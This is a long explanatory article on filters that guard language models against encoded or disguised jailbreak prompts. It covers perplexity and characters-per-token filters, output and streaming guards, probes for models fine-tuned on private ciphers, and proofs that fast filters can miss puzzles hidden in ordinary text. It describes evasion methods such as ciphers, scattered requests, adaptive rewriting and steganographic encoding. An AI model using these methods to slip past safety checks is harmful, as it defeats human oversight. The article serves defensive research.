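Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. The perplexity is 20 if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, and 1,000 if every probability was 1 in 1,000. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

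The pair used GPT-2, a small and old model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 attack prompts containing machine-made gibberish and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, mainly single words and short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or a language other than English. The gibberish made the attack prompts long, so the pair trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. This raised a combined score, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, from 87.2% to 94.2%. The classifier still missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set, because they read like normal text.

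Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their data, so the filter passed all of those requests and left them to other defences. It caught nearly every prompt with machine-made gibberish, but it also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions. A version that checked ten tokens at a time flagged 9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16% depending on which model calculated the perplexity. They judged that dropping about one harmless prompt in ten would be "untenable" and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

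They also tested an adaptive attacker whose search program was designed to keep perplexity low. Nearly all of the resulting prompts could pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the ten-token version, and pushing perplexity lower made the attack ineffective. They used the search programs available in 2023 and warned that better ones might change the result.

A threshold may also work badly on prompts other than those used to set it. When Yang and colleagues compared DecipherGuard with a perplexity filter, they set the filter's threshold at 106, following a method that aims to flag about 1% of safe prompts. The filter blocked 28.67% of their disguised attacks. By the same calculation as for DecipherGuard, its combined score of 45.83% implies that it also blocked about 27% of harmless prompts, so it hardly distinguished the two. Either the threshold worked badly on these prompts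 or one of the reported figures is wrong.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later paper from Google, reports the same strength and weakness when attackers hide instructions in e-mails that an AI assistant retrieves. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text.

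### Counting characters per token

In *Broken-Token* (October 2025), Shaked Zychlinski and Yuval Kainan of the software company JFrog proposed a test that takes less compute, which is to divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. This works because of how most language models split text into tokens.

The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary of tokens from a large body of text. It starts with single bytes (single characters in plain English) and adds the most frequent adjacent pair as a new token. Repeating this thousands of times produces "th", then "the", and eventually a single token for a common word such as "library". A Caesar shift of three places turns "the" into "wkh", which people almost never write, so the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, has to break it into shorter tokens.

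The paper's example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift, the passage is the same length but splits into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so it passes the English and flags the shifted text.

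The count takes almost no extra computation because the system has to split the prompt into tokens anyway, whereas a perplexity filter has to run a language model on it. The count also separated encoded from ordinary prompts much more clearly than perplexity calculated with three small models. One likely reason is that some encoded text is easy to predict. Text in binary, for example, contains only zeros, ones and spaces.

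To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and converted each one to the five common encodings their paper names. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated the encoded prompts from the originals. The last column below is an estimate from their results.

| Tokenizer | Threshold, characters per token | Accuracy on all prompts | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
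|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

False alarms have little effect on the overall accuracy, because only one in six test prompts was ordinary text. The pair also tested the originals against one encoding at a time, so that half of the prompts were ordinary. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% each for binary, Base64, the Caesar cipher and leetspeak. The identical figures suggest that the filter caught practically all the encoded prompts and misclassified the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, the 0.4% error rate in each comparison means that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts.

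Each threshold was chosen and scored on the same prompts, which usually overstates a method's performance. The effect was probably small here because there was only one number to choose and there were about 120,000 prompts.

### Mixed text and other alphabets

A whole-prompt average can miss a cipher surrounded by ordinary English. At the rates in the speech example, about half of a prompt's characters could be in a Caesar cipher before the average fell below 2.92. The pair address this with a sliding window, which applies the same test to a few tokens at a time. Their illustration uses five, and they report that the test works on texts as short as about three tokens.

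They give an example of the window finding an encoded passage, but they don't measure how many ordinary prompts it flags. It probably flags more than the whole-prompt test does, because a 200-token prompt contains 196 five-token windows and only one has to fall below the threshold. If each window independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the prompt would have an 18% chance. Real windows overlap, so they aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter also flagged more ordinary prompts when it used windows.

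Chinese and Arabic cause a different problem. A single Chinese character can be a whole word, so ordinary Chinese has few characters per token and looks encoded. The filter therefore also splits the text with GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks many non-Latin characters into pieces. For example, the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens. Decoded separately, each piece gives at least one character, often a meaningless one, so together they have more characters than the original text. In plain English or Base64, the two totals are equal, so the filter can distinguish Chinese or Arabic from Base64.

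This doesn't settle how to handle reversed or enciphered Chinese text, which the pair chose not to examine because they had seen little evidence that such attacks work. Full-width letters could cause similar trouble, since they also lie outside plain English text and the second tokenizer might classify them as a foreign script. Running NFKC before the count would avoid this.

### When attacks are rare

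Even a false-alarm rate of about 1% can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks, because nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are encoded attacks. A filter that catches 99% of the attacks and flags 1% of the other prompts would flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in a hundred would be an attack.

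The general formula is:

share of flagged prompts that are attacks = (r × a) ÷ (r × a + f × (1 − a))

Here a is the share of all prompts that are attacks, r is the share of attacks the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless prompts it flags. With f at 0.4%, the best estimate in the table above, attacks would make up only 2.4% of the flagged prompts. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the filter could flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,000. The seven collections contain about 20,000 ordinary prompts, so such a filter would have wrongly flagged about two of them.

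The formula also assumes that the false-alarm count includes harmless encoded prompts that were flagged. *Broken-Token* counts flagging a harmless Base64 string as a success, because it tests only whether text is encoded.

### Harmless text that looks encoded

Judging by their names, none of the seven collections specializes in the text most likely to cause false alarms, such as code, hashes, web addresses, chemical notation or personal names. They include instructions about the video game Dota 2, questions about science exhibits, ethical dilemmas and prompts for testing language models, though some may contain a little code or a few web addresses. The estimated false-alarm rates therefore apply to ordinary English prompts and could be far too low for a laboratory or a software company.

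A hash, for example, is a string of apparently random characters that programmers use to identify a file. Hardly any sequences in it are common enough to have a long token, so it would probably look like a cipher. So would chemists' notation for caffeine, `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`, and the random identifiers that often end long web addresses. Program code may be less of a problem, since the text used to build modern tokenizers usually includes plenty of it, but unusual variable names would still break into short pieces. An unfamiliar surname could also look encoded, especially in a five-token window.

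In many of these prompts, the strange part sits inside an English question, so the whole-prompt average would pass them. The sliding window would flag the hash as readily as a cipher, so an operator can't assume that the whole-prompt test's low false-alarm rates still apply after adding the window. To measure the new false-alarm rate, an operator could start with the harmless examples in SingGuard-NSFA, such as the order number A7B3D, and add samples of its own customers' code, formulas and names.

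### Disguises made of ordinary words

Both kinds of filter measure how common the pieces of a text are, so they can't detect a disguise built from common pieces. The simplest case is a metaphor such as "The house of books unlocks its doors at nine", which is worded differently from the library sentence but uses everyday words. Code words such as the "food flavorings" in Anthropic's example are also common words, and they might even raise the number of characters per token if they are longer than the words they replace.

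Formal logic written out in prose is similar. "For every building x, if x is a library, then there is a time t at which x opens, and t is nine o'clock" is an unusual way to give opening hours, but nearly every word in it is a single token. The same statement in logical symbols might well fall below the threshold, so an attacker would use the prose.

Rare languages that use the Latin alphabet are harder to predict. The Welsh version of the library sentence, "Mae'r llyfrgell yn agor am naw.", has 31 characters, so the filter would pass it if GPT-4o's tokenizer split its six words and full stop into ten tokens or fewer. A tokenizer trained on a fair amount of Welsh would probably stay within that limit, and the sentence would then reach a guard that may not understand Welsh. If the tokenizer used eleven tokens, the filter would flag ordinary Welsh as a cipher. The second tokenizer doesn't help,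 because it identifies unfamiliar scripts and Welsh uses a familiar one. A language detector would have to distinguish Welsh from a cipher.

An adaptive attacker can thus avoid the filter by choosing a disguise that reads like language. The filter still blocks many easy disguises, including home-made ciphers that a fixed list of decoders would miss, as long as they turn words into unfamiliar sequences of letters.

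### Block, ask again or check again

Many flagged prompts are harmless, so how the operator handles them matters as much as the filter. Blocking every flagged prompt takes the fewest resources and is the easiest policy to explain to an auditor, but in the hypothetical service above, it would turn away about 10,000 harmless prompts a day to stop 99 attacks. Blocking them all might be acceptable for a bank's assistant, which would receive few harmless encoded prompts.

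If a system asks the user to write in plain language, an honest user who can comply only has to send one more message. An attacker who complies has to send the request in plaintext, where guards work best. But asking doesn't help someone whose question is about the string itself, such as a hash, which can't be rewritten in plain language. As with blocking, an attacker also learns which disguises the filter detects and can keep trying others.

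The third choice is to send flagged prompts to a stronger guard, which is close to what Jain and colleagues recommended. This adds little cost because so few prompts are flagged. A guard that adds 25% to the cost of the system when it checks everything would add roughly 0.25% if it checked only 1% of similar traffic. A harmless user whose prompt was flagged would notice at most a short delay.

The stronger guard must be able to read the encoding, or it will probably pass the prompt, just as smaller guards pass Morse code. A sensible order is to try the available decoders first, give the result and the original to the stronger guard, and refuse the prompt and ask for plain text only when neither the decoders nor the guard can make sense of it. Most hashes and formulas inside an understandable question would then get through.

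Jain and colleagues also suggested using flagged prompts to help identify malicious users. One flagged prompt is poor evidence of malice, and even repeated flags are ambiguous, since a chemist who pastes in formulas every day would trigger more flags than most attackers.

### A service that refused unsupported languages

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, refuses some of the text it receives. Websites send it comments, and it returns scores for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. According to Google's code documentation, the service returns an error if it can't detect a comment's language or doesn't support every language in the comment. A comment partly in English and partly in an unsupported language therefore gets no score.

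Perspective API refused text that it didn't detect as a supported language, which also stopped encoded text. Yang and colleagues left the service out of their main comparison because it refused prompts in Base64, Zulu and a Caesar cipher, none of which needed its own rule.

When a comment comes back with an error instead of a score, the website's own program determines whether to block it. If the program publishes unscored comments, people can evade moderation by writing in an unsupported language. If it rejects them, someone writing in Zulu can't take part. Holding the comment for a human moderator avoids both problems but takes staff time, and a website that doesn't support Zulu may have nobody who reads it.

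Developers can also accidentally switch off part of the check. If a request states the comment's language, the service uses that language instead of the one it detects. A website that labels every comment as English would presumably get an English score for a Zulu comment or a Base64 string, and that score would mean very little.

Another Google service classifies text more leniently. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.language v2.types.ClassifyTextResponse* describes a response with a flag showing whether the language is officially supported. If it isn't, the service may still classify the text on a "best effort basis". A similar flag in a safety guard would let the operator keep the verdict but treat a "safe" label with suspicion, for instance by sending the prompt to a multilingual guard.

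Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective API's last day and attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

### Who loses by refusal

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists languages such as Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. This support was fairly broad for a service of its kind, and most of the people it left out spoke smaller languages. Guards and translators often already serve these people worst. Asking them to write in plain English doesn't help if they don't know English, and it may exclude them from the service altogether.

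Filters based on perplexity or characters per token also affect other groups. Programmers, chemists and mathematicians send unusual strings as part of their work, as do security analysts, who may need to decode a suspicious message to find out whether it is dangerous. People who misspell many words, including learners and some people with dyslexia, could also trigger a filter more often, especially in short messages, where a few odd tokens have a large effect on the score. Most of these users would not know why the system had refused, so an operator that uses such a filter should at least tell them that the format was the problem and offer another way to ask.

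## Checking and restricting what the model may write

When an encoded question gets past the input guard, an output guard can still check the answer. Suppose a user asks in Base64 when the library opens, and the target model replies, "The library opens at nine." The output guard can classify that reply without decoding any Base64, because the target model has already decoded the question.

If the user also asks for the answer in Base64, the output guard receives `VGhlIGxpYnJhcnkgb3BlbnMgYXQgbmluZS4=` and has the same problem as the input guard. The operator then has to decode the answer before the guard checks it, or stop the target model from writing encoded text at all.

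### What an output filter adds

Many tests of attacks on language models leave out the safety filters that a commercial service would have. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) included these filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They combined five public test sets, removed requests that overlapped in meaning, and paired each of the 417 harmful prompts that were left with a harmless one on the same topic. They tested ten published attack methods on seven models and recorded separately what each of six filters caught in the prompts and in the answers.

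The benefit of checking answers is clearest for an attack that hides the request in a programming task.

| Target and filter | Caught in the prompt | Caught in the answer | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's moderation filter | 1% | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard | 39% | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation filter | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% |

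With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, Llama Guard caught 39% of these attacks when it checked only the prompt and 79% when it also checked the answer. OpenAI's filter went from catching almost none to catching 53%. Both targets are old models, but the filters caught more because the target did the decoding, and newer models can do that too.

The last column includes prompts that the target refused or misunderstood, so it isn't an attack success rate. Without a filter, 54% of these prompts got a harmful answer from GPT-4 Turbo. With OpenAI's filter, the attack success rate could therefore be between 1% and 47%. It is probably nearer the low end, since the filter flagged about as many answers as were harmful.

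For the same reason, a filter that flags few answers hasn't necessarily failed. Another attack, built on nested fictional scenes, got harmful answers from GPT-4 Turbo only 6% of the time, so an output filter had little to catch.

Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. For one attack, Llama Guard is listed as catching 92% of the prompts, so at most 8% could have passed both checks, but the listed figure is 21%. The rows in the table above don't have this problem.

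Xin and colleagues also measured false alarms, using undisguised prompts. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 99% of the harmful prompts and 14% of the harmless ones. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged every prompt of both kinds, so its near-perfect record against the attacks doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. One harmless prompt that filters flagged was a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

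These rates are for prompts, but harmless answers could also be flagged by mistake. If Llama Guard also flagged 6% of harmless answers, independently of the prompts, checking both would block nearly 12% of harmless exchanges. The share should be lower in ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts in this test were all on sensitive subjects.

An adaptive attacker can also optimize against an output filter. The team tested an attack that uses a language model to rewrite a prompt until it works. The target was the open model Mistral 7B behind OpenAI's filter. The standard version succeeded 28.4% of the time. When the attack kept rewriting until the answer also passed the filter, it succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% with no filter. It needed about 3.4 rounds of rewriting on average instead of 2. The paper concludes that filters make attacks meaningfully harder, but one or two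 extra automated rounds add little work. A stronger filter might have blocked more of these attacks, since OpenAI's missed nearly a quarter of harmful prompts even in plaintext.

### When the answer is disguised too

Anthropic's first output guard read only the model's answers, so it relied on the input guard to prevent the use of codes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the input guard to block any prompt that tried to set up a code or asked for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt.

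A language model generated training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The examples were then altered by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known attack methods and combining these changes. Performance generally improved as more kinds of alteration were added.

On a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, a version of the target with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%. Normal safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input guard reduced it to 2%, and adding the output guard as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the output guard stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that the input guard missed.

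That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of attacks that used methods it had not been trained on, while the target model alone blocked 14%. The attacks included ciphers and translations, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report two weaknesses in the two-guard design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text, and they could have the target disguise its answer. Both tricks make the target less capable. Two attacks that combined them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. Guessing among four options would give 25%,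 so the first attack left little of the model's ability above chance and the second left about half. An attacker who keeps experimenting may find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

The single guard that replaced these two first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches as the target writes it. Checking the answer also helps with scattered requests, because the target often puts the pieces together at the start of its answer. The team didn't need to train a special guard, since the existing input guard worked well when they also gave it the answer.

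Anthropic paid outside testers to attack this system and three others. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the two-guard system | Serious failures found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
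| One guard reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard first, larger guard if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger guard if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found two failures in 226,000 attempts. The two-guard system's failure rate predicts about four, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 predicted by the same rate. That difference is harder to explain by chance, but the testing campaigns also used different target models, and the later ones used different questions and rewards. Experts outside the paid program still found attacks that worked across all the questions against the system with a small guard first, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

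The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the two-guard system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### Decoding the answer, or refusing to write in code

An operator can run the same decoders on answers as on prompts. A user who invents a code normally has to explain it to the target model, so a guard that receives the prompt also receives the explanation. A language model can use that explanation to decode the answer, though this adds another model call.

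Sharma and colleagues used this kind of decoding step only to grade their tests, when no user was waiting for the answer. A language model turned disguised answers, such as those in Base64, into plain English, and another model then compared them with a checklist of harmful details.

It takes less work to forbid encoded answers altogether. Sharma and colleagues also tried an ordinary language model as an output guard, for comparison with their trained guards. They instructed it to flag any answer in a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the answer meant, and any answer that was completely unintelligible. The trained input guard had a similar rule for prompts that try to teach the model a code.

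Such rules catch codes that no decoder recognizes, but they also block harmless work. A cryptography student who asks the target to put the library sentence into a Caesar cipher would get a refusal, as would a programmer who needs a Base64 string to test an e-mail program. A novelist inventing a language could break the rule on new languages. A translator could break the rule on unintelligible text just by working in a language that the guard can't read.

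Overall refusal rates hardly show how a ban on ciphers affects legitimate users. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a harmless cipher, blocking all of them would raise the refusal rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Wrongful refusals can be concentrated in one subject, as they were in chemistry. The guards that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points blocked another 3.4% of ordinary chemistry conversations and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger guards generally made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the mistakes come from a guard's limited ability to judge chemistry. A better guard wouldn't reduce the refusals caused by a flat ban on ciphers, because it would have to block even the ciphers it recognized as harmless.

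An operator could avoid some of this problem by leaving the encoding to an ordinary program. The target would write, for example, "The library opens at nine," the guard would check that sentence, and the program would then shift the letters or convert them to Base64. This suits programmers and students who use standard codes, but it doesn't help translators, because only the target can write the translation.

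### Allowing only listed languages and formats

An operator can list what the target model may write instead of listing forbidden codes. This list can differ from the list of accepted inputs. For example, a service could accept questions in Welsh but answer only in languages that its output guard handles well. A Welsh speaker would then get an English answer instead of a refusal, but that answer is useless to someone who doesn't read English, and the restriction would make a translation service pointless.

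A language detector can enforce such a list, and simple rules can reject code blocks or unexpected alphabets. A rule that allows only Latin letters would still allow a Caesar cipher, which uses the same letters. The detector would probably catch a long passage in that cipher, but it has less text to judge in an answer of two or three words. Restricting the language also can't reveal what ordinary words stand for, so the detector would label an answer about "food flavorings" as English whatever the phrase meant. There is a proof that no output filter can catch every disguised answer.

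A list of allowed formats for a programming assistant would have to include code. The operator could allow code and block only strings that look encoded, but that would also block things programmers need, like file hashes and test data.

### A fixed schema with one open field

The strictest restriction is a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the values each field may take. The system can check the finished answer and reject it if it doesn't fit the schema, or it can enforce the schema while the target writes, by removing every token that would break it and letting the target choose among the rest.

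A library's customer-service assistant might have five fields.

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Branch | One of 12 branches |
| Topic | Opening hours, loans, fines, rooms or other |
| Day | One of seven days |
| Time | One of 48 half-hour steps |
| Message | Any text up to 300 characters |

The first four fields allow 12 × 5 × 7 × 48 = 20,160 different answers. Choosing one of them conveys log₂ 20,160, or about 14.3 bits, roughly as much as three random letters. A user could still get the target to spell out a message through its choice of answers, but it would take a very long series of them.

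The message field removes most of this protection. A schema check confirms only that the field contains text of the right length, so a Base64 string passes. The target can encode 225 characters of plain English in 300 characters of Base64. It could also write a harmful sentence without encoding it. A system with this schema therefore needs an output guard for the message field about as much as a system with no schema would.

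The library could remove the message field and have a program build the reply from the other four, such as "The Central branch opens at 9:00 on Monday." This prevents the model from writing free text to the user, but the assistant can no longer explain why a fine is higher than expected. If the library keeps the field, it can shorten it, allow only listed languages, and send the text through the decoders and the output guard.

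A schema can also weaken safety if it leaves the target no valid way to refuse. In the library example, "other" could serve as a refusal if the program responded to it with a standard message that the assistant can't help. Without such a value, the target would have to answer every request.

### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Chat services usually stream answers, showing them piece by piece. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues studied, the average answer was about 607 tokens. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back an answer of that length until the guard has read it all would delay the first word by about 12 seconds.

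A streaming guard instead estimates after each token whether the finished answer will be harmful. Anthropic's first output guard was trained to use the highest estimate so far:

score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, … , pₜ)

Here p is the estimated probability at each token. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The score uses the maximum because a later harmless sentence can't undo a decision to stop. A guard that wrote its verdict as a word classified answers more accurately, but Anthropic chose one that produces a number at every token because it was simpler to use with streaming.

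Stopping an answer partway doesn't take back what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues measured this by running the guards on 10,000 answers to attack prompts and cutting each blocked answer where the guard would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text before the cut was already harmful. Software errors can let more text through. During the paid attacks on the prototype, one tester seemed to have found a method that worked on every question, but a bug had been sending up to 128 more tokens after the guard flagged an answer.

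Training a streaming guard is difficult because many harmful answers begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers share a first paragraph, and only one becomes harmful later. If the training labels apply to whole answers, ordinary training teaches the guard to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in their probe by giving most of the training weight to the tokens it scored as most likely to be harmful, so harmless openings had little effect.

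They also averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens:

average = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

A positive score indicates harmful text and a negative score indicates harmless text. If one alarming word scores 8 and its 15 neighbours score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the word alone doesn't stop the answer. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best in tests. The deployed system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number.

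Encoded answers make streaming harder. A program can decode Base64 as it arrives, because each group of four characters decodes separately. With a Caesar cipher, the program needs enough text to work out the shift, and by then the user may have the first few words. Some reordered texts make no sense until they are complete. An operator could hold back only the answers that look encoded and stream the rest, so most users would notice no delay.

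A slow guard can't keep up with streaming. In Xin and colleagues' tests, o3 let almost no attacks through, but it took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent to check each prompt and answer. (Their text gives the time in milliseconds, but their table gives seconds, which is much more plausible for a reasoning model.) A guard like that could review a suspicious answer while the system holds it back, but it couldn't check an ordinary answer every few words.

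### Detecting a model that has learned a private code

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training their own version on examples they supply. A malicious customer can teach the model a private code this way, then train it to answer harmful questions in that code. The provider normally checks the training examples with a moderation filter, but each encoded example looks harmless. When the customer later uses the model, both the questions and the answers are in a code that is new to the provider's guards.

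Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a test for detecting such models. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 70B on seven codes, and others on harmless tasks such as answering general questions or predicting what a protein does. Five of the codes replaced characters with other characters or numbers. The other two hid the message in verse that read like ordinary poetry.

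They compared four monitors on harmful prompts written in the codes. The probe read the fine-tuned model's internal activity, and its training included four of the seven codes.

| Monitor | Detected in the five character codes | Detected in the two verse codes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87.4% and 88.5% |
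| The probe | 96.8% to 100% | 100% and 99.3% |

The moderation filter was useless here. The Claude model, which was told to watch for encrypted messages, did very well on text that looked encoded but much worse on verse. The fine-tuned model could understand the verse codes, but a provider can't rely on it, because the customer could train it to give false reports. The probe still detected at least 96.8% of the prompts in the three codes that were new to it.

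But all the encoded test prompts were harmful, so the results don't show that the probe can tell harmful messages from harmless ones in the same code. The probe did poorly when the team trained it only on plaintext, and improved a lot after they added one family of codes. If the encoded training examples were also all harmful, the probe may have learned to treat any encoded text as harmful. The results from He and colleagues are more encouraging on this point, because their probe needed no retraining once a model had learned the ciphers.

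Flagging every private code might be good enough for a provider, because few honest customers need to teach a model a secret code. Some do use their own shorthand, such as product codes or abbreviations in medical notes, which the study didn't test directly. The probe was at least 99.9% accurate on the protein tasks, which suggests that technical material alone doesn't trigger it. Youstra and colleagues propose two thresholds, one for blocking the clearest cases and one for sending doubtful cases to review. A reviewer could then ask the customer what the code is for.

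Attackers are also limited to encodings that a model can learn. The team tried two stronger forms of encryption but dropped them because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them. This limit is unlikely to last, since larger models in the study lost less of their reasoning ability when they worked in encoded text.

The team didn't test the probe against an adaptive attacker. They also mention a method in which a model learns to signal an answer by choosing between two harmless phrases, such as two ways of refusing. An output guard would find only a polite refusal, with nothing to decode. The team left open whether their probe could detect this.

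## What no fast filter can decode

Decoders, translators and guards all miss some disguises. Better engineering could help them catch many of these, but two groups of researchers have proved that some would still get through. One group studied filters that have less computing time than the target model. The other studied filters that judge an answer without knowing how the user asked the model to write it.

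### A message that takes time to open

Suppose someone encodes a request so that decoding it takes ten seconds of continuous computation. A filter that must decide within a tenth of a second can't decode it in time, but the target model has longer, so it can decode the request and answer it. The filter could block all encoded requests, but this doesn't help if the encoded request looks exactly like an ordinary question about library hours.

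Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that both the lock and the disguise are possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. They later revised the paper as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They define a filter as any program that accepts or rejects a prompt, which includes a guard, a set of decoders or both together.

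Their lock is a time-lock puzzle, which cryptographers devised in the 1990s for sending messages that nobody could read until later. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another number, n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The person who made the puzzle can skip the squarings because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. A rule from number theory lets them replace the exponent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4. The solution is then 2⁴, or 16.

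In a real puzzle, n is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find them from n. Without them, the solver has to do every squaring in turn, so a thousand processors would be no faster than one. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. A large quantum computer would break this puzzle, though newer puzzles are based on a problem that may resist quantum computers.

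### What the theorem states

The proof also needs a precise meaning for "looks exactly like an ordinary question". Suppose a filter receives prompts from two sources, one innocent and one harmful. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags each:

advantage = |P(flags a harmful prompt) − P(flags an innocent prompt)|

The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every filter within a given time limit has an advantage close to zero. Someone with unlimited time might still separate them easily.

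A guard therefore blocks the harmful prompts at about its false-alarm rate. If it blocks 1% of innocent prompts, it blocks about 1% of the harmful ones. To block half of the harmful prompts, it would have to block about half of the innocent ones too.

Ball and colleagues start with any language model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. They prove that there is a modified model, and a source of disguised harmful prompts, for which no filter much faster than the modified model can distinguish the harmful source from the innocent one. The modified model gives the disguised prompts practically the same answers as the original model would give the undisguised requests. On innocent prompts, the two models almost always behave identically, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the difference. The result covers filters trained on the model's answers, but not filters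 that use the model's internal activity.

The theorem counts a filter as "much faster" than the model if it takes far fewer than t^ε steps when the model takes about t, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. The paper gives no value for ε. If it were 0.5 and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a guard that uses a quarter of the model's computation. The team concludes that safety must get at least as much computation as capability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

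In this version of the theorem, the hidden message must also be so short that it can do little more than identify an entry in a list of harmful requests that the modified model already has.

### Hiding the puzzle in ordinary words

A language model writes by choosing each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. Suppose "The library opens at nine" and "The library opens at 9" are equally likely. Either a coin toss or one bit of a secret message could determine which one the model writes, and nobody who sees only the finished sentence can tell which was used.

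A longer text involves many such choices, so it can carry a whole locked puzzle. Ball and colleagues convert the puzzle into a form that looks like coin tosses to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. The resulting prompt looks like any other prompt from the innocent source. If a fast filter could recognize such prompts, it could distinguish the puzzle from real coin tosses, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure. The modified model works out which choices produced the text, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

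The puzzle takes a lot of text because the prompt has to carry at least two numbers about as long as n, and a secure n has roughly 2,000 binary digits. Text with a perplexity of 20 can encode about 4.3 bits per token, so the prompt would need more than 900 tokens. An assistant that accepts only short questions leaves too little room for the puzzle, and one that accepts only a few fixed choices leaves far less.

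Ball and colleagues prove that if the user and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail, because it lacks the key. The shared-key version also allows longer messages. The nearest practical case is a customer who fine-tunes a model on a private code, although the codes Youstra and colleagues tested were far weaker than real encryption.

### Answers that do harm later

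Output filters need a separate theorem because they can read the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in the answer, so they consider answers whose harm appears only later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

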